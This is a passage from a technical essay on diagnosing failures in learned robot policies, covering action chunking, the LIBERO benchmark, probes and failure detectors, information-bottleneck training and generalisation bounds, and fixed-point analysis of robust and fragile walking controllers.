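# Diagnosing failures in learned robot policies from their internal representations

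## Robot policies, their activations and what a diagnosis must show

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into a robot's next movements. Its behavior comes from training and is encoded across millions or billions of numerical weights, which makes its failures hard to explain. For example, if a robot arm has to pick up a black bowl and the gripper closes just short of it, the network may have computed the wrong position for the bowl, or it may have had the position right and issued the command to close too early. Both faults look the same on video, but the first calls for work on the policy's vision and the second for work on its timing.

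Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* to argue for examining the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an image into movement. If those numbers contain a signal for "about to close" while the signal for "gripper near the bowl" stays off, the early command becomes the better explanation. How good that explanation is depends on how the policy works and what else the researcher has checked.

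### From observation to movement

A policy runs in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, which usually consists of one or more camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. In many recent systems it also includes an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Large policies split this input into tokens, which are small patches of the image or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per token that also contains information from other tokens. The vectors that a layer outputs at one step are its activation. The last part of the network converts these vectors into an action, which for a single arm is often seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. The robot then moves, and the policy receives a new observation of the changed scene. One complete attempt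 at a task is called a rollout.

Most current policies for robot arms output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. In the notation of *SAFE*, a study of failure detection (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives the observation o_t at time t and outputs a chunk of H actions, A_t = [a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}]. The robot executes the first H′ of these actions, and the policy then computes a new chunk from a fresh observation. Until then, no new image influences the movement. So if the gripper closes too early at the eighth action of a chunk, the activations to examine are those from seven steps earlier, when the policy computed the chunk.

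### Training, and why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, usually of a person steering the robot by remote control. Training looks for the policy π that maximises Σ log π(a_t | o_t), the total log-probability of the demonstrated actions given the accompanying observations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrated actions. The policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as a widely used way to train walking controllers. The typical problem with this method is the gap between the simulator and the real robot, which developers narrow by varying the simulated conditions during training.

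A cloned policy trains only on situations that the demonstrator got into, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning meets the results of its own actions from the start. This exposes the cloned policy to the compounding-error problem. Once a small error takes the arm off the demonstrated path, the images look less familiar, the next error becomes more likely, and the arm drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound, under which a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps on its own. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps. The paper's remedy is to run the learned policy, have the expert label the states it reaches with the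 right action, and train again on the enlarged dataset.

The theoretical results are worse for robot arms, because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path avoid this problem, and action chunks can too.

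In practice chunks help a great deal. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on ten long simulated household tasks. Policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 19.8% of attempts, chunked ones in 88.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from acting on older observations, since a policy that recomputed every action from an image several steps old still reached 86.8%. The older image contains less of the policy's own accumulated error. (On some precision tasks in another benchmark the delayed policies did fall well short of chunking, so this is only part of the story.)

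Lazzati and colleagues also found a cause of failure outside the network. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A single image does not show how long the arm has been waiting, so a single-step policy can only mix "wait" and "move" in some proportion. Searching the policy's activations would not reveal how long the arm has waited, because the input never contained that information.

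However, chunking does not make errors die out. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the physical system shrinks small deviations at a steady rate. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that assumption on twelve simulated tasks. The experiment adds an error about as large as the policy's usual error to one action and measures how far the robot then departs from an undisturbed run. In demonstrations of a lifting task, the deviation clearly grew over the next 24 steps from 21.1% of the starting states and clearly shrank from none of them. Most of the growth comes early, so the share with clear growth was 69.7% over the first 8 steps alone. Letting the policy replan after the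 error often stopped the growth but hardly ever reversed it.

Goyal injected only single errors, so the results don't show how successive errors add up. They suggest that a small deviation tends to persist, which complicates diagnosis because the visible failure can come long after its cause. By then the policy is processing scenes unlike those it trained on, so odd activations late in a failed attempt may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

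### Three designs that recur

Walking controllers are small networks, with under 10 million parameters according to Frey and colleagues. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studies a typical one on a simulated four-legged robot. The network takes in 36 numbers: the body's velocities and orientation, the commanded velocities, and the angle and speed of each of 12 joints. Two ordinary layers pass these to a recurrent layer of 128 cells, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, and the network outputs 12 motor torques. The reward favours matching the commanded velocity and penalises things like knee collisions. The memory is 256 numbers, two per cell, so a researcher can record all of it at every step, or shift it in a chosen direction and observe how the robot walks.

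Policies for robot arms now often start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. One example, OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), has 7 billion parameters and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Each of its actions consists of seven numbers. For each number, the developers divided the usual range in the training data into 256 equal bins and replaced a rarely used token in the language model's vocabulary with each bin. The model outputs a movement as seven tokens, one after another, and produces about six movements a second on a single consumer graphics card. At each step it receives a single image and the instruction, with no history (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025).

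The other recurring VLA is π0.5, built by the company Physical Intelligence and described in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It produces continuous movements with an action expert, a separate and smaller set of weights. The design comes from its predecessor, which has a 300-million-parameter action expert on top of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model (*π0*, 2024). The expert starts with random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions over ten passes, using the larger model's activations. In the version that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the expert has 18 layers of width 1,024 and outputs 50 actions at once. A researcher can therefore examine activations in both the vision-language model and the expert, but finding the bowl's position in the vision-language model does not establish that this information reaches the expert.

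### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from one simulator, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, and it has since become a standard test for VLAs. It has 130 tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations for each. A run succeeds and ends when a logical condition on the simulated world holds, such as the bowl being on the plate. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one factor. The other 100 tasks mix these factors, and the ten longest form LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran both VLAs for 200 attempts per suite.

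| Suite | What changes between tasks | OpenVLA success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the right one of two identical bowls stands | 75.5% | 98.5% |
| Object | which object to pick up | 74.0% | 99.5% |
| Goal | what to do with the same objects | 74.5% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | longer tasks of mixed kinds | 58.0% | 93.5% |

The simulator is very useful for diagnosis because it gives the bowl's true position at every frame, which researchers can compare with the activations. But the best policies seldom fail there. To get enough failures from π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues shifted and rotated objects until about 30% of attempts failed. Findings on such failures may not apply to those that occur in a robot's ordinary use.

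### Reading activations and scoring alarms

Two tools come up throughout this literature. A probe is a small model trained to predict one quantity, such as the distance from gripper to bowl, from the activations of a policy whose weights stay fixed. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing.

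Either can feed a failure detector, which scores each attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detector's AUROC is the chance that a random failure scores above a random success. For example, say four failed attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six successful ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all six success scores, 0.6 is higher than five, and 0.3 is higher than three. The failure therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

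The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to run on a working robot. At 0.55 the detector catches three of the four failures and also stops one of the six successful attempts, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 catches every failure but interrupts half of the successes. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses half of the failures. The AUROC should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate. Ahmed and colleagues compared two detectors on π0.5 in simulation that had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.991 and 0.988, but false-alarm rates of 3% for one and 6% for the other. Neither figure shows when the alarm came, and an alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the bowl.

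### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a probe reads the bowl's position from the policy's activations in the failed attempt, and the position is three centimetres too close. Accurate predictions on attempts outside the probe's training data would show only that the activations encode the bowl's position. The error may still not have caused the failure, because a network may well carry information that never affects its output. Shi and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on VLAs, much of which established what the activations encode without testing whether the policy uses that information.

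A stronger claim is that the quantity correlates with failure. To support it, a researcher has to compare failed attempts with successful ones, and the correlation should hold on new attempts, preferably on new tasks. Gu and colleagues found such a pattern in a model related to π0.5. When they plotted its activations on LIBERO-10, those from failed attempts at different tasks clustered in the same region. In one example, the robot drops a pot halfway through, and the activations move into that region as the attempt starts to go wrong. This pattern is useful for raising an alarm, but it doesn't explain why the robot dropped the pot.

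Correlations cannot show that the policy acts on the quantity. To test this, the researcher has to change the activations while the policy runs and see whether the movement changes as predicted. One method is clamping, which holds a feature at a chosen value. Clamping needs a control because almost any large disturbance inside a network will affect the arm's movement, so Ahmed and colleagues also clamped other features and random directions.

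To support the wrong-position explanation for the gripper's failure, a diagnosis needs a probe that shows the error in this attempt and a comparison showing that such errors are rarer when the robot succeeds. It also needs an intervention that corrects the encoded position partway through, changes nothing else, and tests whether the gripper now closes on the bowl. If the gripper still closes short, and the correction did reach the part of the network that computes the movement, then the position error was real but did not cause this failure, and the early command to close becomes the leading explanation.

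## Information bottlenecks in theory and in training experiments

When a robot policy reaches for a bowl in the wrong place, it may have lost information about the bowl's position at any stage between the camera image and the motor command. Information theory can be used to measure such losses, and people often call the stage where one happens a bottleneck. The same word also refers to a training method that deliberately discards information, in the hope that a policy with less irrelevant detail in its activations will cope better with new scenes. The same mathematics describes both. Although the training method is meant to prevent failures, too much compression can cause the kind of loss that a diagnosis is meant to find.

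### Measuring a loss in bits

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. The standard definition is

I(X;Y) = E[ log( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ] = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If X and Y are independent, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1, so the mutual information is zero.

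By the data-processing inequality, if X influences Y only through Z, then I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so no later processing can restore information about X that Z has lost. In a policy, the image affects the action only through the layers in between. If the bowl's position is missing from a layer, the fault lies at that layer or earlier, and retraining only the layers after it won't help.

For example, if a bowl is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the table, its side contains 1 bit of information. A probe trained on one layer predicts the correct side 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the probe's output contains 0.53 bits about the side. But the arm reaches towards the correct side only 60% of the time, so by the same calculation its reach contains 0.03 bits about the side.

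So 0.97 bits have gone missing in total, of which 0.47 seem to disappear by the time of this layer and 0.50 after it. That is only just over half, but it is the least that the later layers can have lost. The probe computes its output from the activation, so by the data-processing inequality the activation contains at least 0.53 bits, and a better probe might find more. The researcher should therefore start with the later layers. (VLAs that encode an instruction without using it have a loss of this kind.)

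The inequality holds only if everything the action depends on passes through Z. This condition fails if the probe reads only one image token, because information about the bowl can reach the action through the other tokens. It also fails if the probe reads only one layer and the action expert reads others as well.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a policy's actions are correct. If a policy always reaches for the wrong side, its movements contain a full bit of information about the bowl's side, but it never succeeds. A low value isn't always a fault either. If the arm starts every attempt by rising straight up, those first movements contain no information about the bowl's side, and the task doesn't require any at that point.

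### Compression as a training objective

The information bottleneck, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Tishby and colleagues, turns these quantities into something to train on. Let X be the input, Z the activation and A the demonstrated action. Training then minimises

L = β I(X;Z) − I(Z;A).

The first term penalizes all the information the activation retains about the input, and the second rewards the activation for predicting the action. β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 0.001, retaining another bit about the input is worthwhile if it adds at least 0.001 bits about the action. With β above 1, the best solution is to retain nothing, because one bit about the input can never provide more than one bit about the action. At values between these, the activation should lose the pattern on the tablecloth but keep the bowl's position.

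Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, applied this idea to robot policies. In their set-up, separate encoders turn the image, the joint readings and the instruction into feature vectors, and X is all of these vectors joined end to end. A fusion module combines them into Z, and a small network computes the action from Z. Since squared error is easier to train on than I(Z;A), they minimised

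β I(X;Z) + ‖π(x) − a‖²,

where π(x) is the policy's action and a is the demonstrator's.

The hard part is I(X;Z), because nobody can write down the probability distribution of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Bai and colleagues estimated it with mutual information neural estimation, or MINE, which trains an extra network T to give a score to any pair (x, z). The method rests on the inequality

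I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T(x,z)] − log E_shuffled[e^T(x,z)].

The first average pairs each x with the z that the policy computed from it. For the second, the program shuffles the z's within the batch so they no longer match their x's. T is trained to maximize the right-hand side by giving real pairs high scores and mismatched pairs low ones. If Z contained nothing about X, the two kinds of pair would be indistinguishable, and no network could push the expression above zero. Meanwhile, the policy is trained to lower this estimate while matching the demonstrated actions.

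### Results with and without compression

Bai and colleagues tested four policies on 40 LIBERO tasks, with three training runs for each version and 20 attempts per task. They trained on 45 of the 50 demonstrations for each task. The policies differ mainly in how they combine features over time. BC-MLP uses ordinary layers, BC-RNN uses a recurrent network, and BC-Transformer and BC-VILT use transformers. BC-VILT has about 10 million parameters, so these models are much smaller than OpenVLA or π0.5. Success rates without and with compression, in per cent, were as follows.

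| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 16.5 → 27.7 | 19.0 → 31.5 | 29.3 → 41.0 | 2.3 → 2.7 | 16.8 → 25.7 |
| BC-RNN | 15.2 → 26.0 | 13.3 → 17.7 | 30.7 → 35.2 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 15.4 → 20.5 |
| BC-Transformer | 67.8 → 74.2 | 41.8 → 45.7 | 68.0 → 72.5 | 15.8 → 18.0 | 48.4 → 52.6 |
| BC-VILT | 76.2 → 83.8 | 43.0 → 52.0 | 67.2 → 70.7 | 6.5 → 8.7 | 48.2 → 53.8 |

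With compression, the estimate of I(X;Z) for BC-VILT on LIBERO-Goal was a quarter of its value without compression, and the success rate was 7.7 points higher. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the original activations contained a lot of redundant information.

A second set of experiments used 14 CortexBench tasks in four simulators, including robot hands, a tabletop arm and simulated walkers. The experiments compared six visual encoders, four pretrained and frozen and two smaller ones trained from scratch. Compression raised the average score for all six, by between 1.3 and 4.7 points. It also helped in most of the comparisons on a real arm, including some with CogAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Each real-arm task had only ten attempts, so a single lucky grasp could raise the success rate by ten percentage points.

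The paper suggests that gains were smaller on LIBERO-Spatial because its tasks depend on structural information, which too much compression can destroy. This fits BC-VILT, which gained only 3.5 points there, but BC-MLP gained 11.7 points on the same suite, slightly more than on Goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Latent Representations in Behavior Cloning* (2025), gave the same reason for the small gains on the long tasks. The later version instead says that the policies were too small for such tasks, and supports this with an experiment in which a policy with a 90-million-parameter action head went from 78% to 84% on LIBERO-Long. Excessive compression is therefore probably not what limits the gains on long tasks.

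### Did the compression cause the gains?

Results vary widely between training runs. With compression, BC-MLP's 27.7% on Goal has a standard deviation of 12.0 points over three runs. BC-Transformer gained 4.5 points on Spatial, where the standard deviation with compression is 10.3. BC-VILT's gains on Goal and Object are better supported, at roughly three standard errors each. Results without compression are noisy too. BC-VILT scored 56.2% on LIBERO-Object after training on ten demonstrations per task, but only 43.0% after training on the full set, which has more than four times the data. That 13-point drop is larger than the difference compression made on that suite.

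All 16 comparisons in the table show a difference in the same direction, which is evidence that the effect is real. But β varies between experiments, from 0.0001 to 0.005, and trying several values gives the compressed policy more chances to do well than the plain one gets.

The CortexBench results are weaker evidence. Bai and colleagues tested each policy after every 5 or 10 passes through the training data and reported its highest success rate. The best of up to 20 noisy scores will exceed the policy's typical score, and reporting it favors methods whose scores vary more. On LIBERO they avoided this problem by using the policy from the end of training. Even with the highest scores reported, the compressed policy did worse on CortexBench in 19 of the 84 combinations of encoder and task. With one encoder, success at pressing a button fell from 68.0% to 54.7%.

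A more basic objection is that training may not have reduced I(X;Z) itself. MINE gives a lower bound on I(X;Z), and lowering the bound need not lower the true value. The true value could stay at 10 bits while the estimate falls from 8 to 2 because T no longer detects the dependence between x and z. Training even favours such solutions, since the penalty depends only on the estimate.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, describe this problem in a related setting. Their system learns a task from video of a differently built robot, and it penalises information in its activations about which of the two robots an image shows. They noticed that the estimator of this information can miss it by getting stuck at a poor solution, so they trained two estimators independently and always used the higher estimate. They also limited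 how sharply the next part of the network can respond to small differences in the activations, so that it could not use information the estimators had missed.

An upper bound on the mutual information I(X;Z) is safer. *IronMan* (2026) uses one in a policy that compresses features of predicted video before computing the action. For each input x, the encoder outputs a normal distribution q(z|x) rather than a fixed vector, and the policy draws z from it. The average distance (KL divergence) between q(z|x) and a standard normal distribution is always at least I(X;Z), so lowering it limits how much information z can carry about x. If every input produced the standard normal distribution, the distance would be zero and z would carry no information about x.

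Even if I(X;Z) did fall in the policies that Bai and colleagues trained, the gain could be a side effect of adding a penalty, since many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. They argue against this with maps of visual attention, in which the compressed policy's attention is concentrated on the arm and the target object, with less on the background. I think the maps alone are suggestive at most. A comparison with a penalty of similar strength that doesn't involve I(X;Z) would be a more direct test.

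### The theoretical case for compression

Bai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to compress. It concerns the generalisation error, the gap between a policy's average loss on new examples and its average loss on its n training examples. Citing a 2019 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ this gap is at most

√( (2·I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ).

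But *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2019 bound with a first term of 2^I(X;Z), two to the power of the mutual information. The robotics paper has two times the mutual information instead.

The exponent comes from a counting argument, which *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) sets out for classification. An activation with I bits of information sorts the inputs into about 2^I groups. If each group can get one of two labels, there are about 2^(2^I) ways to label them all. Standard generalization bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of possible solutions, and here that logarithm is about 2^I.

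The difference matters a great deal. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give these limits on the gap:

| I(X;Z) in bits | Limit with 2·I | Limit with 2^I |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 3.2 |

If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. The version with the exponent reaches 1 at about 16.6 bits, where 2^I equals 2n, and each further bit doubles the number of examples needed to keep the bound at 1. Specifying the bowl's position to one of 64 intervals in each of three directions already takes 18 bits. The bound also assumes independent examples, but neighbouring frames of a demonstration are nearly identical. If only the 450 demonstrations in a LIBERO suite are counted as independent, the bound reaches 1 at 9.8 bits.

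The bound with the exponent is also not a theorem for policies that learn their own activations. Kawaguchi and colleagues call it a conjecture, because its proof is incomplete and treats the encoder as fixed before training. When the encoder learns from the same data, a counterexample exists. Suppose an encoder outputs a single bit. It has memorised "left" or "right" for every training image and outputs "left" for all others. Its output contains at most 1 bit about the image, so the formula limits the gap to less than 0.01. But the error is zero in training and 50% on new images if "right" is correct for half of them.

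Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that covers learned encoders. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

√( (I(X;Z|A) + I(φ;S)) / n ),

where I(X;Z|A) is the information Z retains about the input beyond what the action accounts for, and I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder φ depends on the training set S. This one grows only with the square root of the information, without an exponent. The memorising encoder no longer slips through, because its I(φ;S) is enormous. Bai and colleagues cite this result as well, but their training penalises only I(X;Z), so it may leave the encoder's dependence on the training set untouched. Kawaguchi and colleagues themselves conclude that compression is one way to control the generalisation error and not a necessary one.

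*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) gives a more pessimistic analysis of bounds based on compressing the input. It derives a requirement of about 2^(H(X)/ε) examples, where ε is the tolerated error. With an input entropy H(X) of just 10 bits and ε = 0.1, that is 2^100 examples. The paper concludes that such bounds can't explain why deep networks generalise when ε is small.

All these bounds also apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover the compounding errors of a cloned policy.

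### What a probe can measure instead

For many networks, I(X;Z) is infinite and so isn't a meaningful number. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation. If different inputs also produce different activations, the activation identifies the input exactly, and specifying a point on a continuous scale exactly takes infinitely many bits. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that this happens in some networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. With functions that set all negative values to zero, many inputs can share an activation, and I(X;Z) can be finite.

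Because computers round numbers, the mutual information between a layer and its input is finite, but it is still a poor measure of compression. Take a set of 50,000 different images, all equally likely. Any layer that assigns each image its own vector contains log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits about which image it was. Training could squeeze the vectors into a tiny region without changing this figure, even if they then differed only in the seventh decimal place. So when a MINE estimate falls to a quarter of its earlier value, it is probably because the small network that MINE uses has more trouble matching activations to inputs, not because the layer has lost information.

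Goldfeld, Van Den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, got around the problem by studying networks with noise in their activations, so that vectors closer together than the noise become hard to distinguish. They found that activations come to carry less information about the input during training because the activations for inputs of the same class cluster together. They also found evidence that this compression may not be what makes a network generalise. The broader theory is that networks first fit their data, then compress it, and generalise well as a result. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* similarly concludes that none of these claims holds in general.

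A probe avoids the problem because it measures usable information, which is how much a particular kind of model can reduce uncertainty by using the activation. The 0.53 bits in the bowl example are usable information for the type of probe the researcher chose. If all the vectors shrink together until noise hides the differences between them, the probe's accuracy drops, as it should.

Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. The camera image contains at least as much information about which side the bowl is on as any later layer does, but a linear probe on the raw pixels may do little better than chance, since the bowl, the arm and the lighting all change the same pixels. A few layers later, the same kind of probe may be right 90% of the time, because the layers have put the information already in the image into a form that a simple model can read.

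A probe's limits are useful for diagnosis, because the rest of the policy can also extract only some of the information in a layer. But they make a fall in probe accuracy between two layers ambiguous. The information may be gone, or it may have moved into a form that the next layer can use but the probe can't. A stronger probe helps distinguish these cases, although a very strong one may extract information that the policy itself never could.

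### What compression can throw away

Even with a perfect estimator, we would still have to decide which information to keep, and some plausible answers are wrong. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examined this question for reinforcement learning in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They call a representation sufficient if an agent that sees nothing else can still learn the best policy. They assume that the agent has data on every state and optimises each objective perfectly, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

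One objective, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), keeps whatever helps to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. Rakelly and colleagues proved that the resulting representation is sufficient for any reward. However, it also retains everything predictable in the scene, whether or not it is relevant.

Several popular methods leave out the action and use the objective I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t), which is not sufficient. In a counterexample with four states, random actions lead from two of the states to the same next states with the same probabilities, so merging those two states does not lower the objective. But the action that leads to the reward from one of them is wrong in the other, so an agent that can't tell them apart earns only half of the best possible return.

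Another common choice is to keep the information that reveals which action the agent took between two states, I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t). This can discard anything the agent has no influence over. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, whose colour a self-driving car needs to know but can't change. Adding a term for predicting the immediate reward doesn't fix this in general.

Behaviour cloning with a bottleneck has a different objective but raises a similar concern. I(Z;A) rewards information that predicts the demonstrator's action in the situations the demonstrator encountered. If no demonstrator ever dropped the bowl, then "the gripper is closed and halfway to the plate" predicts the next action just as well as "the gripper is holding the bowl", and keeping both does not improve the prediction. A policy that has kept only the arm's position will continue to the plate even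 if it has dropped the bowl. Policies that copy their previous action take a similar shortcut, since in smooth demonstrations the last action predicts the next one very well.

A policy can lose information without performing any worse. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that have to cope with a hidden condition, such as a load of unknown weight. It separates the information needed to identify the condition from the information needed to act well. If two loads require the same movements, the robot's activations don't need to distinguish them. So if a probe can't read out the weight, there is a bottleneck, but it can explain a failure only if the loads require different actions.

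### Compression in policies from 2026

Recent policies often compress by limiting the number of visual tokens. *See What Matters* (2026) reduced the number in π0.5 to one, from the 256 normally used in this set-up. Average success on LIBERO was 96.6%, against 96.7% with all 256. The paper interprets the single token as a strict information bottleneck that removes background noise and irrelevant textures.

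It shows that most of the tokens are redundant on LIBERO. It shows less clearly that the policy works with much less information, because a single token is a long vector of continuous numbers, and a token from an image encoder usually also contains information from other parts of the image. LIBERO is also an easy test of this because its test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of compression within one policy. The policy has 48.9 million parameters and no vision-language model. A pretrained encoder turns each camera view into 256 tokens, and a resampling step condenses them into 48, using the instruction to help select what to keep. A separate part of the network generates the actions. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on LIBERO, about the same as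 the far larger π0.5. When the researchers passed on all the tokens instead, success fell to 83.2%.

So compression improved performance by almost 14 points here, though perhaps not only because it reduced the amount of information. Passing on every token presumably also removes the step in which the instruction selects the relevant parts of the image. Freezing the pretrained encoder during training lowered performance by 19.8 points, so compression wasn't the only thing that mattered. Each version was trained with a single random seed, so small differences between versions wouldn't mean much, but these are large.

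Chen and colleagues then added a variational information bottleneck, the type of penalty that *IronMan* uses, to the 48 tokens. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 95.8% to 33.0%. All ten tasks in this suite use the same objects in the same arrangement, so the image doesn't show which task to perform. Without any instruction, the policy succeeded 9.2% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking one of the ten goals at random. The researchers attribute the drop to 33.0% to the loss of visual detail selection based on the instruction.

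They also describe a way to check for such losses without running the robot. They freeze the part of the policy that produces the visual tokens, train a small probe to predict the demonstrated action chunk from these tokens, and measure the probe's error on data it hasn't seen. This error indicates how much usable information about the action is available at the point of compression.

A probe for the instruction could easily miss the fault. In this design, the instruction also reaches the action generator through separate tokens that bypass the visual bottleneck, so the probe would probably decode the instruction correctly even while the robot heads for the wrong object.

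## What differs inside stable and unstable controllers

A policy can have all the information it needs about a scene and still fail because it is unstable. In a walking robot, this usually means a small disturbance, such as a slip or a push, grows from one step to the next until the robot falls. The network's weights stay fixed while this happens, so diagnosing it means studying how the activations change over time. Training can also be unstable. A policy that has learned to walk may get worse as its weights keep changing, and sometimes never recovers. The two problems need different measurements, and a controller can have one without the other.

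### Fixed points of a recurrent controller

A recurrent controller computes its next hidden state (its memory) from the current one and the new observation, h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u_t). For a constant observation u, a fixed point is a hidden state h* that the network maps to itself, h* = F(h*, u), so the memory stays there until something disturbs it.

To find fixed points, researchers start from many random hidden states and use gradient descent to minimise ‖F(h, u) − h‖², the squared distance the state moves in one step. A search that reaches zero has found a fixed point, and searches that end at the same point are counted once. The method can miss some fixed points, so the count is a lower bound.

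Close to a fixed point, each step of the network approximately multiplies a small deviation by a matrix J. Each entry of J is the rate at which one number in the next state changes with one number in the current state. If a deviation points along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, every step multiplies it by λ. With λ = 1.05, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 1.05^50 = 0.115 after 50 steps, which take one second in many walking controllers. With λ = 0.95, the same deviation would shrink to 0.0008. If λ is complex, the deviation rotates as it grows or shrinks, and its growth depends on the magnitude |λ|.

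If all the eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle, which states approach along some directions and leave along others. If the largest magnitude is about 1, the fixed point is marginally stable.

This calculation leaves out feedback through the robot's body. On a moving robot, a change in the hidden state changes the motor commands, which change the next observation. If this feedback subtracts a tenth of the deviation at each step, the growth factor of 1.05 becomes 0.95 for the whole loop, and the deviation shrinks towards zero. Feedback can also destabilise a network that is stable on its own.

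### A robust walker and a fragile one

Rush and colleagues searched for fixed points in the controllers of a simulated four-legged robot, an ANYmal. They compared two recurrent networks with the same architecture. To adjust the weights, training traced the effects of the memory back over 16 steps (0.32 seconds) for the first network and only 4 steps (0.08 seconds) for the second. Training for both networks also included random pushes on the robot, of at most 0.23 times its body weight in each direction.

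The researchers then pushed the robots sideways as they walked, with forces of up to four times their body weight. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from pushes of up to 3.5 times body weight on one side and 3 times on the other. For the 4-step controller, the limits were 2.5 and 1.5. The researchers also tested a network without memory, and versions of all three networks trained without pushes. They ran each of the six networks on 100 robots for every combination of 17 forces and two durations, a total of 20,400 trials. Memory by itself was no advantage, since the network without memory did best among those trained without pushes.

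With its sensory input set to zero, the robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle between them. The fragile one had seven: two attractors, a marginally stable point and four saddles. When told to stand in place under these conditions, the robot with the robust controller stood still, while the one with the fragile controller kept stepping. The fragile controller's additional unstable directions could explain the stepping, because they keep the hidden state moving and the motor commands change with it. But its attractors were also further from the centre of the path its hidden state follows during walking, which may also matter.

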